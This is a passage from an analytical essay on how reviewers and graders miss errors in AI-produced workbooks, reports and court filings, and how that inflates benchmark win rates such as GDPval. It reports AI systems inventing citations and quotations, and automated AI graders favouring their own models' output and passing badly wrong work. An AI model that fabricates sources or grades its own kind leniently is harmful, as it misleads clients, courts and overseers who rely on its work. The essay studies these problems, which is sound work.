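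The judge accepted 30% to 35% of the 105 badly wrong workbooks, depending on the run, when it was given recalculated copies, and 43% to 52% when it was given the submitted files. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol treated a bond's entire final payment of $15,900 as interest, so the reported gain on retiring the debt was $15,825 instead of $825. Working from the formulas in the submitted file, the judge marked the payment as handled correctly and gave full marks. When it could see the calculated values, it gave 2.7 out of 4 and named the errors.

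Excel normally calculates the values when a person opens such a file, so human graders are less likely to see this problem. They could still see it in a preview window or in any program that reads only stored values. Recalculation can also reveal other errors. Poeltl and colleagues found generated workbooks whose formulas turned into #NAME? errors, which Excel displays when it doesn't recognise something in a formula.

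### Reports and slides

The nearest strict measurement for text documents is DELEGATE-52, from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). The Microsoft researchers took real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and subtitles, and asked a model to edit each one and then, in a separate session, undo the edit. For example, the model might split a ledger into one file per type of expense and then merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document.

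The score measures how similar the result is to the original, using rules specific to each field. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers a recipe's score a lot, but reordering the ingredients doesn't lower it.

| Model (April 2026) | Similarity after 2 edits | Similarity after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |

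Laban and colleagues report that the damage came from a small number of severe errors. A reader of the final version could easily miss them, because a ledger with a changed amount looks like any other ledger. Comparing the document with an earlier version would reveal them, but GDPval graders never receive earlier versions.

Current models may do better than those tested, and few deliverables go through 20 such edits. The documents were also short, at roughly 3,000 to 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words at most), and the models had to rewrite them without tools. When Laban and colleagues gave four models a basic set of tools, the results were six points worse on average, even though a program can move ledger entries without retyping them.

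DELEGATE-52 measures whether models preserve what a document already contains. It doesn't count fabricated figures or wrong citations in reports that models write from scratch. Counting those would require someone to trace every claim to its source, as a reviewer of the charity's memo would have to do with the $81,000 average. The strict spreadsheet tests don't cover such reports either, so there is no pass rate here for reports to compare with those for workbooks.

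For slides, the closest evidence is a set of 24 chart tasks in SpreadsheetBench 2, where an AI judge checked whether each chart plotted the right data and followed the requested format. The paper reports that Claude Opus 4.6's charts met 62.5% of the criteria on average. But that figure is almost certainly a strict pass rate, meaning that nine of the 24 charts broke at least one criterion. All eight models' scores are exact multiples of 1/24, and Claude's overall rate of 34.9% is possible only if it passed 15 chart tasks outright. The score combines wrong data with wrong formatting, so it can't show how many charts would mislead a reader. A chart in a workbook is also easier to check than one on a slide, because its data are in the same file.

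### What a reviewer has to open to see the error

The errors in these tests fall into three groups according to where a reviewer could see them.

| Where the error is visible | Examples from AI work |
|---|---|
| On the page | Answer cells left blank; #NAME? errors after recalculation; a product used by more than 100% of customers |
| In a formula | Typed results where formulas belong; a range one quarter off; a tax payment booked as money coming in; an indicator that shows "OK" when checks are broken |
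| Only against the request, a source or an earlier version | Three missing tenancies; a full monthly salary paid twice a month; a ledger entry altered during editing |

Poeltl and colleagues sorted every workbook with a wrong answer by cause, which gives a rough idea of how common each cause is. The system misread the instructions in 44% of these workbooks. In 28% it departed from standard professional practice, for instance by comparing two profit figures with different definitions. Another 15% were delivery failures such as blank answer cells, 11% were mistakes in building the model, and 2% were implausible results that a simple check would have caught.

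If delivery failures and implausible results are visible on the page, a reviewer could spot about 17% of these cases without opening a formula. An expert who reads the formulas should also see the building mistakes and lapses in professional practice, which make up about 39%. Finding the remaining 44% requires checking the work against the instructions. These divisions are approximate, since an expert might notice a doubled salary bill from its size alone.

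Better models make errors that are harder to see. Misreadings and poor professional judgment caused 85% of the wrong workbooks from the 12 Claude and GPT systems, compared with 52% of those from the eight other systems. Poeltl and colleagues found that stronger systems made far fewer mistakes in building and delivering the workbook, but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgment. This is more direct evidence than the Danish newspapers against Lijo's assumption that errors stay equally easy to find as models improve.

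One task requires 130 results from a model that covers ten years day by day. Seven systems gave the balance of the owners' invested capital, 933.6 million, when the correct answer was the cash movement, 26.4 million. A reviewer who traced the 933.6 million would find a correctly calculated figure, and would catch the error only by rereading the question.

The shares of errors by cause come from finance workbooks and may not hold for other work. Yen and colleagues count only five GDPval tasks that involve financial spreadsheets. A nurse's care plan or a film editor's schedule may have very few formulas, so its errors would mostly be ones a reader can see on the page or can find only by checking a source.

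### Why a strict pass rate is not a win rate

An AI system can have both a low strict pass rate and a high win rate, even if graders notice every error, because the human deliverables it competes against have errors too, as field inspections of workbooks suggest. If few human deliverables would meet every criterion, a system that meets them all 16% of the time might still be ahead.

Researchers rarely check human work against the same list. Poeltl and colleagues report no human baseline. SpreadsheetBench 2 treats the experts' workbook as the correct answer, so human work passes by definition. Two other experts solved each task before release to confirm that answer, but some errors seem to have remained. Hasanbeig and colleagues had AI reviewers audit 19 of the 259 tasks, and the reviewers judged the experts' workbook wrong in 11. The 19 were tasks where attempts by three different models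 had led the researchers to revise the grading list, so the error rate across all tasks is probably much lower. If the AI reviewers were right, at least 11 of the 259 reference workbooks, about 4%, have errors.

Strict checks can also fail good work. One task asked for a thorough audit of a workbook, including replacing typed values with formulas. The model replaced a typed interest rate of 0.053 with a link to a cell that calculates the same value. The cell-by-cell check counted this as a mismatch and failed the workbook because the model had changed cells it was supposed to leave alone. Across the three models, 37 workbooks failed only because of differences in cells the task had not asked to be changed. An expert comparing two deliverables would probably ignore or even prefer many of those differences.

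In these invented cases, an AI system and a person each do 100 tasks. To make the arithmetic clear, the graders notice every error, always prefer the deliverable with fewer errors, and call a tie if the numbers are equal.

| Errors in the AI deliverables | Errors in the human deliverables | AI strict pass rate | AI win rate, wins only | AI win rate, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two in each | Three in each | 0% | 100% | 100% |
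| None in 90, one in each of the other 10 | None | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| None in 40, five in each of the other 60 | One in each | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the first case, the AI wins every comparison, but none of its deliverables meets the full list. In the second, it meets the list nine times out of ten but never wins, because the person makes no errors. In the third, the two rates match, but the AI system's client would receive 60 deliverables with five errors each. The win rate would be the same if each of those had fifty errors.

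## Published and filed documents in which AI errors passed review

The researchers who ran the strict checks found the errors before any client relied on the work. In the cases below, AI errors reached a published report or a court before anyone found them. These cases show how errors got through, but not how often that happens.

### A government report with invented sources

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page welfare review by the consulting firm Deloitte (Fortune, 2025), for which it had paid A$440,000, or about US$290,000. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, list three academic references that don't exist and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The corrected version removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, so the number of errors probably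 depends on whether one counts invented works or the places that cite them.

Staff at both Deloitte and the department had the chance to check the report before it went online. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. The press was reporting them by August, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025), so finding them took two months at most. The department posted the corrected version on October 3, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

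Rudge probably had an advantage over the earlier readers. According to Cyber Daily, the report attributed invented works to his own colleagues, and someone who knows what his colleagues have written will notice a title they never wrote. Anyone else would have had to think of searching for each title, though a search takes only a minute or so. A grader in a test like GDPval works in the right occupation but will rarely know a narrow field this well, and would also have to look things up.

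In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a language-model service, and maintained that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. If so, the errors would not have changed a decision, but they were still material in the other sense because the client received a partial refund. Fortune (2025) quotes Deloitte's statement in an article about a second Deloitte report with fabricated research, this time for a government in Canada.

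### Two filings, one of which nobody may have checked

Court filings are easier to check than consulting reports because every case they cite should be in a public record. In *Schlichter v. Kennedy*, a California appeal, a lawyer filed a petition and an opening brief that together contained four false citations. The court questioned him about the citations on September 19, 2025, and ruled in November. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's "Repeated Claims That the Spurious Citations Resulted from Clerical Errors"* (2025) reproduces much of the opinion.

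All four citations named real cases but gave volume and page numbers that matched no case. A search by number would have exposed them immediately, as the lawyer found when he tried it after the court's order. A search by name would have turned up a real case, and only someone who read it would have learned that it didn't support the argument. The judges needed patience to find the errors, but no special knowledge.

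The lawyer blamed clerical errors and claimed to have verified the citations, but the court found neither claim credible. The case is weak evidence about how well review works, because the filing may not have been reviewed at all.

A 2026 case is more informative because someone did check the draft. While reading a motion to keep evidence out of a personal injury trial, Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. of the federal court in Louisiana found seven quotations that the cited rulings either did not contain or did not support. According to the lawyer's explanation in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), he had written the brief with Claude, and a law clerk had caught other fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer then asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

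The clerk's discovery of several invented quotations should have made the lawyer more suspicious, since the draft probably contained others. Auditors reason the same way when they use the errors in a sample to estimate the total. Instead, he just asked the tool that had made the mistakes to fix the ones already found. The judge compared the quotations with the text of the earlier rulings. In May he fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but he granted part of the motion, so the client still got some of what the brief asked for.

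In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*).

### Readers with good reasons to look

Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University professor who has studied AI for 15 years, told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that an AI app inserted a fake citation when he used it to polish one of his own papers. He said the citation got through several layers of peer review before one editor noticed it. This is better evidence than the California case that real reviewers miss invented sources, although peer reviewers are mainly supposed to judge the science.

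Latham & Watkins, a large law firm, filed an expert's statement for its client Anthropic in which Claude had given the wrong title and authors for a cited paper. Hiltzik (2025), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession*, reports that the firm called its failure to notice the errors "an embarrassing and unintentional mistake". The paper was real, so a reviewer who checked only that it existed could have passed the citation.

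Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to find false citations, which could discredit the other side. But ABA Journal describes a case in which they apparently learned of the fabrications only when the court demanded an explanation. A court in Minneapolis called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations to cases that turned out not to exist.

Courts have also issued documents containing AI errors. A federal judge in Mississippi issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision, misidentified the parties, invented passages of the law in dispute and attributed statements to fictitious people. The court explained that a law clerk had used AI and that the draft should never have gone out. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the appeals court took the case away from the judge in October 2026.

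### What the largest collection of cases counts

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had 99 cases in May 2025. By November 23, 2026, it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI system had made up. Most entries involve fake citations, but false quotations and other invented arguments also count. He leaves out cases where invented material was only alleged, with a few exceptions that he calls a judgment call. He doesn't try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court filings.

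Many entries provide no evidence about professional review because they involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October, when 1,492 of the 2,184 cases were American. It attributed 885 of the American cases to people without a lawyer and 587, or 39%, to lawyers (Vaquill, 2026). In 321 of the 587, the AI tool is listed only as "implied", so some of these errors may be ordinary human ones. Only 116 are marked as leading to a professional sanction, since the database also includes warnings and orders to explain.

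The number of cases per quarter has fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools. Part of the fall may come from cases being added to the database late, so the latest figures will probably rise. The database grew by 150 cases between Vaquill's count and Robert's, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. Courts also rule some time after a filing, so each quarter's decisions partly reflect the tools and habits of earlier quarters.

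### Why the count can't give a rate

The number of recorded cases depends on four things that nobody has measured:

N × e × (1 − r) × f

where N is the number of filings written with AI, e the share with invented material, r the share of those that a reviewer corrects before filing, and f the share of the rest that a court finds and writes about. Suppose lawyers and litigants made a million such filings. If 2% had invented material, reviewers caught 80% of those and courts wrote about half of the remainder, the database would have 2,000 cases. It would also have 2,000 if 5% had invented material, reviewers caught half and courts wrote about 8% of what was left. The reviewers' detection rate is 80% in one version and 50% in the other, and the public record looks the same.

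The record omits both the errors that reviewers fix and the errors that nobody finds. As Charlotin told Hiltzik in 2025, "I can only cover cases where people got caught." He has since told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Social Science Space (2026) similarly notes that the total is tiny compared with the number of lawsuits filed in the United States each year. But the right comparison is with the number of filings that used AI, which nobody knows.

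Topaz and colleagues estimated how often biomedical papers cite fabricated references. They searched four databases for the titles of 97.1 million references from 2.47 million papers, and counted a reference as fabricated if none of the databases had it. They found 4,046, in 2,810 papers, as The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports. That is about one paper in 880 over the whole period, but the rate rose from about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. The researchers suspect language models, though they don't rule out other causes such as companies that sell fake papers.

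The audit counted fabricated references that remained after peer review, so it can't show what share reviewers caught, but it does suggest why they would miss many. According to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, 2,564 of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. The papers averaged about 39 references each, so a reviewer who looked up five at random would have a 13% chance of finding the fake in a paper that had only one. Publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers when the researchers checked.

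### Errors that anyone can look up

Invented citations make up most of the known cases, partly because they are easy to prove. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors from Charlotin's database into three main kinds.

| Error | Share of the 3,609 | What a reader has to do to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 53% | Search for the citation |
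| False quotation | 20% | Find the ruling and search its text |
| Misrepresented case | 26% | Read the ruling and judge whether it supports the claim |

The more judgment an error takes to identify, the less likely it is to become a public case. A wrong growth assumption in a financial model may never be discovered. No database lists the correct value, competent analysts could disagree about it, and if sales later fall short, people can blame the economy. Nadia Hicks of the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, notes that AI's legal mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that quietly hurt the client (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A judge has little reason to write about a weak argument whose citations are all real.

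Misread instructions were the most common cause of wrong answers in the test of AI-made workbooks by Poeltl and colleagues. A client who received one of those workbooks could not find the error by searching for a title, as a reader can with a case cited in a court filing. A low number of public scandals about AI-made spreadsheets is therefore poor evidence that the spreadsheets are right.

Invented sources may also become rarer. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, published in a blog post without peer review, which found that the newest models almost never cite academic works that don't exist. If the finding is right, more of the errors left in AI work will be ones that a quick search can't expose, as with the stronger systems' workbooks.

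### What people say about their own checking

A good survey of how often workers check AI output would help to estimate r, the share of errors corrected before release. There doesn't seem to be a well-designed one from anyone without a product to sell, and people's answers might not be reliable anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that an American medical journal found AI-generated text in 36% of its papers, although only 9% of researchers disclosed using AI when asked. Software that detects AI text makes mistakes, so the true gap could be smaller. But people who hesitate to admit using AI have at least as much reason to hide that they didn't check its output.

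Honest survey answers could mislead too. The Louisiana lawyer could truthfully have said that his office checked the draft, because the clerk did. To avoid this, survey questions would have to cover what people checked, against which source, and whether they checked again after making corrections.

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Whether anyone cares about errors may matter more than how diligent individual workers are.

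Records of what reviewers did are more reliable than what they remember or admit. He et al. could measure the decline in code review because the software company logged every human review and comment. Someone who skims a forty-page report and approves it leaves no such record.

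## How missed errors change the AI win rate

Graders leave no record of the errors they miss, so a missed error could have affected any win, tie or loss. How much these errors shift the AI win rate depends on how often each side makes errors and how often graders notice them.

### A model with one possible error on each side

Suppose an AI deliverable has a material error with probability a, and the human deliverable for the same task has one with probability h. The grader notices each error with probability d, so the AI deliverable looks flawed with probability ad and the human one with probability hd. If only one looks flawed, the other wins. Otherwise, the grader decides on qualities such as layout and clarity, and the AI wins with probability s. There are no ties, and errors in the two deliverables are independent.

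The table gives the chance of each case when a is 40% and h is 20%.

| What looks flawed to the grader | Probability | Grader sees every error | Grader sees half | AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the human deliverable | (1 − ad)hd | 12% | 8% | Always |
| Only the AI deliverable | ad(1 − hd) | 32% | 18% | Never |
| Both | ad·hd | 8% | 2% | With probability s |
| Neither | (1 − ad)(1 − hd) | 48% | 72% | With probability s |

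Adding up the cases in which the AI can win gives its win rate:

W = (1 − ad)hd + s[ad·hd + (1 − ad)(1 − hd)]

If s is 0.6, meaning that the AI's work is a little better presented, the AI wins 12% + 0.6 × 56% = 45.6% of comparisons when the grader sees every error. When the grader sees only half of them, the AI's win rate rises to 8% + 0.6 × 74% = 52.4%, which puts it slightly ahead.

Missed errors favor whichever side makes more errors, so the effect reverses when the human makes twice as many as the AI. With a at 20% and h at 40%, the AI wins 65.6% of comparisons when the grader sees every error and 62.4% when the grader sees half of them.

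| AI errors (a) | Human errors (h) | s | Every error seen | Half seen | None seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0.6 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 60% |
| 20% | 40% | 0.6 | 65.6% | 62.4% | 60% |
| 30% | 30% | 0.6 | 55.8% | 57.5% | 60% |
| 40% | 20% | 0.5 | 40% | 45% | 50% |

The third row is an exception to that rule. Both sides make errors equally often, but missed errors still help the AI a little, because more comparisons are then decided by presentation, and the AI is better at that. As d falls towards zero, W approaches s, and the win rate comes to measure only how good the work looks.

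Errors that every grader is likely to miss shift the average vote, so adding more graders doesn't remove the effect of these errors the way it averages out random disagreement.

The error rates in the first row are plausible for financial workbooks. In the strict tests by Poeltl and colleagues, the most accurate system gave a wrong answer in 41% of its workbooks for tasks of medium or higher difficulty. Estimates for human workbooks range from about 5% containing a "show stopper" to 44% containing an error that changes a number, so 20% is a guess within a wide range.

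A d of 50% is a little below the average in the spreadsheet experiments, but the two aren't directly comparable. The experiments measured the share of errors found, whereas d is the chance that a flawed deliverable looks flawed. If a workbook has three errors and the grader has an independent 50% chance of noticing each, the grader will notice at least one 87.5% of the time. But noticing an error doesn't always change the ranking. The police supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate but approved them just as often. If a grader notices 70% of flawed deliverables and ranks the deliverable lower because of the flaw in 70% of those cases, d is effectively 49%.

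The assumption that the human's and the AI's errors are independent matters less. If the human made errors only on tasks where the AI also made one, because those tasks were hard, missing half the errors in the first row would add 5.0 points to the AI's win rate instead of 6.8.

### When AI errors are harder to see

So far, the grader has been equally good at seeing both sides' errors. With separate detection rates, d_A for AI errors and d_H for human ones, and with s at 0.5, the formula becomes

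W = 0.5 + (h × d_H − a × d_A) / 2

If the AI errs 40% of the time (a) and the human 20% (h), a grader who saw every error would report an AI win rate of 40%. A grader who sees 40% of AI errors and 60% of human errors would report 0.5 + (0.12 − 0.16)/2, or 48%. Seeing half of the errors on each side would give 45%, so five of the eight extra points come from missing errors on both sides, and three come from missing more of the AI's errors than the human's. If both sides erred 30% of the time, the same grader would report an AI win rate of 53% instead of 50%.

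Two findings suggest that AI errors are harder to see than human ones. Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval made people accept more of its wrong answers, and Poeltl and colleagues found that stronger systems made far fewer of the visible kinds of mistake. Neither group measured how often reviewers catch human errors in the same kind of work, so the 40% and 60% are only illustrations.

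With weaker models, graders may instead have noticed a larger share of the AI's errors than of the human's. Patwardhan and colleagues report that in 2025 Gemini and Grok often promised files and then didn't deliver them, which is an obvious error. If graders saw 60% of the AI's errors and 40% of the human's, the reported win rate in the example would be 42%. A developer whose models moved from this case to the 48% case would report a six-point gain even if the models made just as many errors.

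### GDPval's 2025 results

Claude Opus 4.1 came first among the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested in 2025. The win rate for OpenAI's models, counting only outright wins, rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5.

Win rates varied with file type. The Decoder gives Claude Opus 4.1 win rates of 46% on PDFs, 45% on Excel files and 48% on PowerPoint files. These probably include ties, since they are close to its overall rate of 47.6%, which does. GPT-5 reached 36% on Excel files and did worse on pure text. The Decoder suggests that layout and visual design probably influenced the graders. That is plausible, but Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the text-only tasks come from different occupations and are of different kinds, so the gap could also reflect the tasks.

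Graders' written reasons give some support to the idea that layout matters. In the 2025 version of the paper, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not follow instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and it was one of the two models with the fewest accuracy errors. The ICLR version no longer ranks GPT-5's reasons for losing this way, but it still attributes many of the model's failures to "obvious formatting errors".

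GPT-5's calculations may have been better than its slides. But graders would cite formatting errors more often even if wrong figures were equally common, because many wrong figures can't be spotted just by looking at the page. The graders' written reasons aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Better presentation can raise the win rate, as an experiment with GPT-5 shows. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the model a longer prompt with instructions to turn every page into an image and look for cut-off text, overlaps and unreadable colors. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. The researchers describe the prompt as encouraging checks for correctness, but the published text is almost entirely about format. It includes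 a step for comparing the files with the request but none for recalculating figures.

In the model's terms, the prompt mostly raised s. That is an improvement, since clients care about legible slides, but a five-point gain can come with no change in how often the numbers are wrong.

Win rates were highest on tasks that take an expert up to two hours and declined steadily on longer ones. Missed errors could make that decline look smaller than it is, because long deliverables have more room for errors and graders probably see a smaller share of them. In a hypothetical example, the error rates on a short task are 20% for the AI and 10% for the human, and the grader sees 80% of the errors. On a long task the rates are 60% and 30%, and the grader sees 40% of the errors. If s is 0.6 for both tasks, the AI's win rate with a grader who saw every error would fall from 52.4% on the short task to 39.6%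 on the long one, almost 13 points. The reported win rate would fall from 53.9% to 51.0%, only about three points.

### Newer scores and who graded them

The latest published win rates are much higher, but it's less clear where they come from.

| Result | Date | What it counts | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% | 2025 | Wins and ties | Experts in the occupation |
| Best model, about 74% | 2026 | Wins and ties | Industry experts, according to the ICLR poster |
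| GPT-5.5, 84.9% | April 2026 | Wins and ties | Not stated beside the score |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | GDPval v2, measure not stated beside the score | Not stated beside the score |

The third row comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026). The same OpenAI table lists 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with ties counted. The last row comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Its discussion of professional work reports the gain on the successor test but no absolute score.

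It matters whether people or software did the grading. In 2025, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the grader agreed with experts less when it judged capable OpenAI models, and they note that models often favor their own output. Automated graders can also miss serious errors. An AI judge tested by Hasanbeig and colleagues accepted about a third of badly wrong workbooks.

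Some scores published under the GDPval name aren't comparable with a win rate because they don't come from experts comparing two deliverables. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, and according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, its first version used Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) uses 201 of the GDPval tasks and scores the AI's work against a list of criteria instead of a human deliverable.

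If experts did produce GPT-5.5's 84.9% score, the model above limits how many errors they can have acted on. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of comparisons, and in that model the AI loses whenever only its own deliverable looks flawed. If 20% of human deliverables had a material error and graders saw every error, at most 19% of GPT-5.5's deliverables could have had one. If 40% of GPT-5.5's deliverables had one and the human rate was still 20%, graders can have acted on at most 41% of the errors.

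Strict tests suggest that current systems fail more than 19% of the time. In *GDP.pdf* (2026), which tests models on questions about professional PDF documents, the two best models passed 30.7% and 29.8% of the items. But these questions differ from GDPval's tasks, and a failed item isn't always a material error, so GPT-5.5 may well have made few errors on GDPval.

### A second look at GPT-5's losses

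Patwardhan and colleagues took the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to human ones and asked other experts in the same occupations to rate how bad they were.

| Rating | Meaning | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation of fraud | About 3% |
| Bad | Not fit for use, but not dangerous | About 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the human's was stronger | About 48% |
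| Model better | The rater disagreed with the original grader | About 23% |

The paper gives 29% for the bad and catastrophic categories together, and the 48% is what remains. GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. As far as graders could tell, at most about 18% of everything it produced would therefore be bad or catastrophic, and about 2% would be catastrophic.

The researchers re-rated only the model's losses because they were studying its failures and defined a failure as a loss. That works for finding out what graders objected to, but it leaves out every failure that no grader noticed. If GPT-5's version of the charity's budget had beaten the human's because it looked neater, it would have counted as a success despite the short salary range, and the researchers would not have re-rated it.

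The 18% leaves out errors in GPT-5's wins, and the number of those errors is unknown. If one in ten wins had an error that made it unfit for use, the figure would rise by about four points. If wins had such errors as often as losses did, it would be 29%. The 18% also leaves out ties.

Even among the losses, the 29% may be too low, because the second group of experts could miss errors just as the first did. The researchers' examples of "bad" were rambling nonsense and completely irrelevant or incoherent answers, which are easy to spot. A rater who overlooked one wrong total in a tidy workbook would probably have called the workbook acceptable.

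Crediting GPT-5 with the 23% of its losses that the second group reversed would raise its win rate from 39% to about 53%. But a second opinion would presumably overturn some wins too. If it overturned 23% of them, the win rate would be about 44%. Patwardhan and colleagues say that the 23% roughly matches the usual disagreement between graders, which supports the lower figure. The category names also mention the model and the human, so the second group probably knew which deliverable was the AI's.

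### Correcting an error count for what graders miss

If researchers knew the detection rate and the false alarm rate, they could correct for missed errors. Epidemiologists make the same kind of correction when a screening test misses some infections and wrongly flags some healthy people, using a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978.

Let p be the true share of deliverables with a material error, d the chance that a grader marks a flawed one as flawed, and f the chance that the grader marks a sound one as flawed. The share marked as flawed, m, is then

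m = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives

p = (m − f) / (d − f)

Suppose graders mark 23% of the AI deliverables and 14% of the human ones as having a material error, and an experiment has estimated d at 50% and f at 5%. The corrected error rates are (0.23 − 0.05)/0.45, or 40%, for the AI and (0.14 − 0.05)/0.45, or 20%, for the human. Dividing by 50% without correcting for false alarms would have given 46% and 28%, overstating the human's error rate by eight points.

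These rates can then correct the win rate. Say the AI won 52.4% of the comparisons:

1. In 10.8% of comparisons only the human deliverable looked flawed (14% × 77%), and the AI won all of those.
2. In 69.4%, both or neither looked flawed. The AI's other wins, 41.6% of all comparisons, came from these, so s is 41.6/69.4, or 0.6.
3. Putting a = 40%, h = 20%, s = 0.6 and d = 100% into the win-rate formula gives 45.6%.

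The corrected win rate depends heavily on the true detection rate, d. With the same data, the corrected win rate would be 42% if d were 40%, and about 50% if d were 70%.

The correction also magnifies chance variation. If 23% of 220 AI deliverables are marked, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Dividing by 0.45 more than doubles that margin, so the 40% could be anywhere from 28% to 52%.

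Using one detection rate for both sides can also mislead. Suppose 40% of the AI's deliverables and 20% of the human's contain errors, and graders see 40% of the AI's errors and 60% of the human's. They would mark errors in 19% of the AI's deliverables and 16% of the human's. A researcher who used a detection rate of 50% for both would estimate error rates of 31% for the AI and 24% for the human. To avoid this, the experiment that measures d would have to include errors like the ones each side makes, and typical AI errors are hard to plant for the same reasons that natural human errors are.

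GDPval's win rate can't currently be corrected this way, because its graders did not judge whether each deliverable had a material error, and d and f are unknown.

### What missed errors do to the time saved

OpenAI's estimate of the time AI saves depends directly on the win rate. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the estimated time per task falls from 404 minutes to about 360, a speedup of 1.12 times. If the true win rate were 34%, the time would be about 380 minutes, which would cut the saving almost in half and lower the speedup to 1.06 times. At a win rate of 28%, AI would save no time.

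The model can easily produce a five-point overstatement, since missing half the errors added 6.8 points in its first example. The results below apply the same reduction to the other AI models in the paper.

| Model | Win rate, wins only | Speed gain, one try | With the win rate five points lower | Speed gain, repeated tries | With the win rate five points lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
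| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.28 | 1.09 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.39 | 1.21 |

In the "repeated tries" columns, the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough. This saves more time, but it also lets more errors through. Suppose 39% of drafts pass review and 5 of every 39 that pass have an error the expert missed. With one try, 5% of tasks end with a missed error, because the expert does the 61% of tasks whose drafts fail review alone. With repeated tries, every task ends with a draft that passed, so about 13% end with a missed error.

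Nobody in the office would notice this loss until someone found the errors. If fixing an error takes as long as doing the task from scratch, missed errors in 5% of tasks add an average of 20 minutes per task, which reduces the gain to 1.06. The whole saving would disappear only if each missed error added about 880 minutes of work, or nearly 15 hours.

Lijo argues that the published gain of 1.12 times is the bottom of a range, because the formula assumes that an expert redoes every draft that doesn't win, though many need only a small repair. If repairs took no time, only the model's 4.5 minutes and the 109 minutes of review would remain, and the gain would be 404/113.5, or 3.56 times. The true figure for this way of working therefore lies between 1.12 and 3.56 if review is perfect. OpenAI's announcement said that models complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure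 counts only the model's running time.

The re-rated losses suggest where in that range GPT-5 might fall. If the expert redid only drafts rated bad or catastrophic, about 18% of the total, the expected time would be about 185 minutes and the gain about 2.2 times. The office would also send out about 82% of drafts instead of 39%, so errors that reviewers overlook would matter about twice as much.

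### Human errors and inattentive clients

Human work has errors too. In the model, missed errors hide part of the AI's advantage when the human errs more often than the AI. Inspectors of real workbooks found so many human errors that this case can't be ruled out.

GDPval's human deliverables may also be unusually good. Each task was reviewed and revised over at least three rounds, and five on average, which is more attention than most office documents get. Suppose the AI in the first example, which makes errors in 40% of its work, competed with ordinary colleagues who also made errors in 40% of theirs. It would win 55.2% of comparisons even if the grader caught every error, which is more than the 52.4% that the half-blind grader reported against cleaner human work. A win rate inflated by missed errors could therefore still understate how well the AI compares with the person who would otherwise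 do the job.

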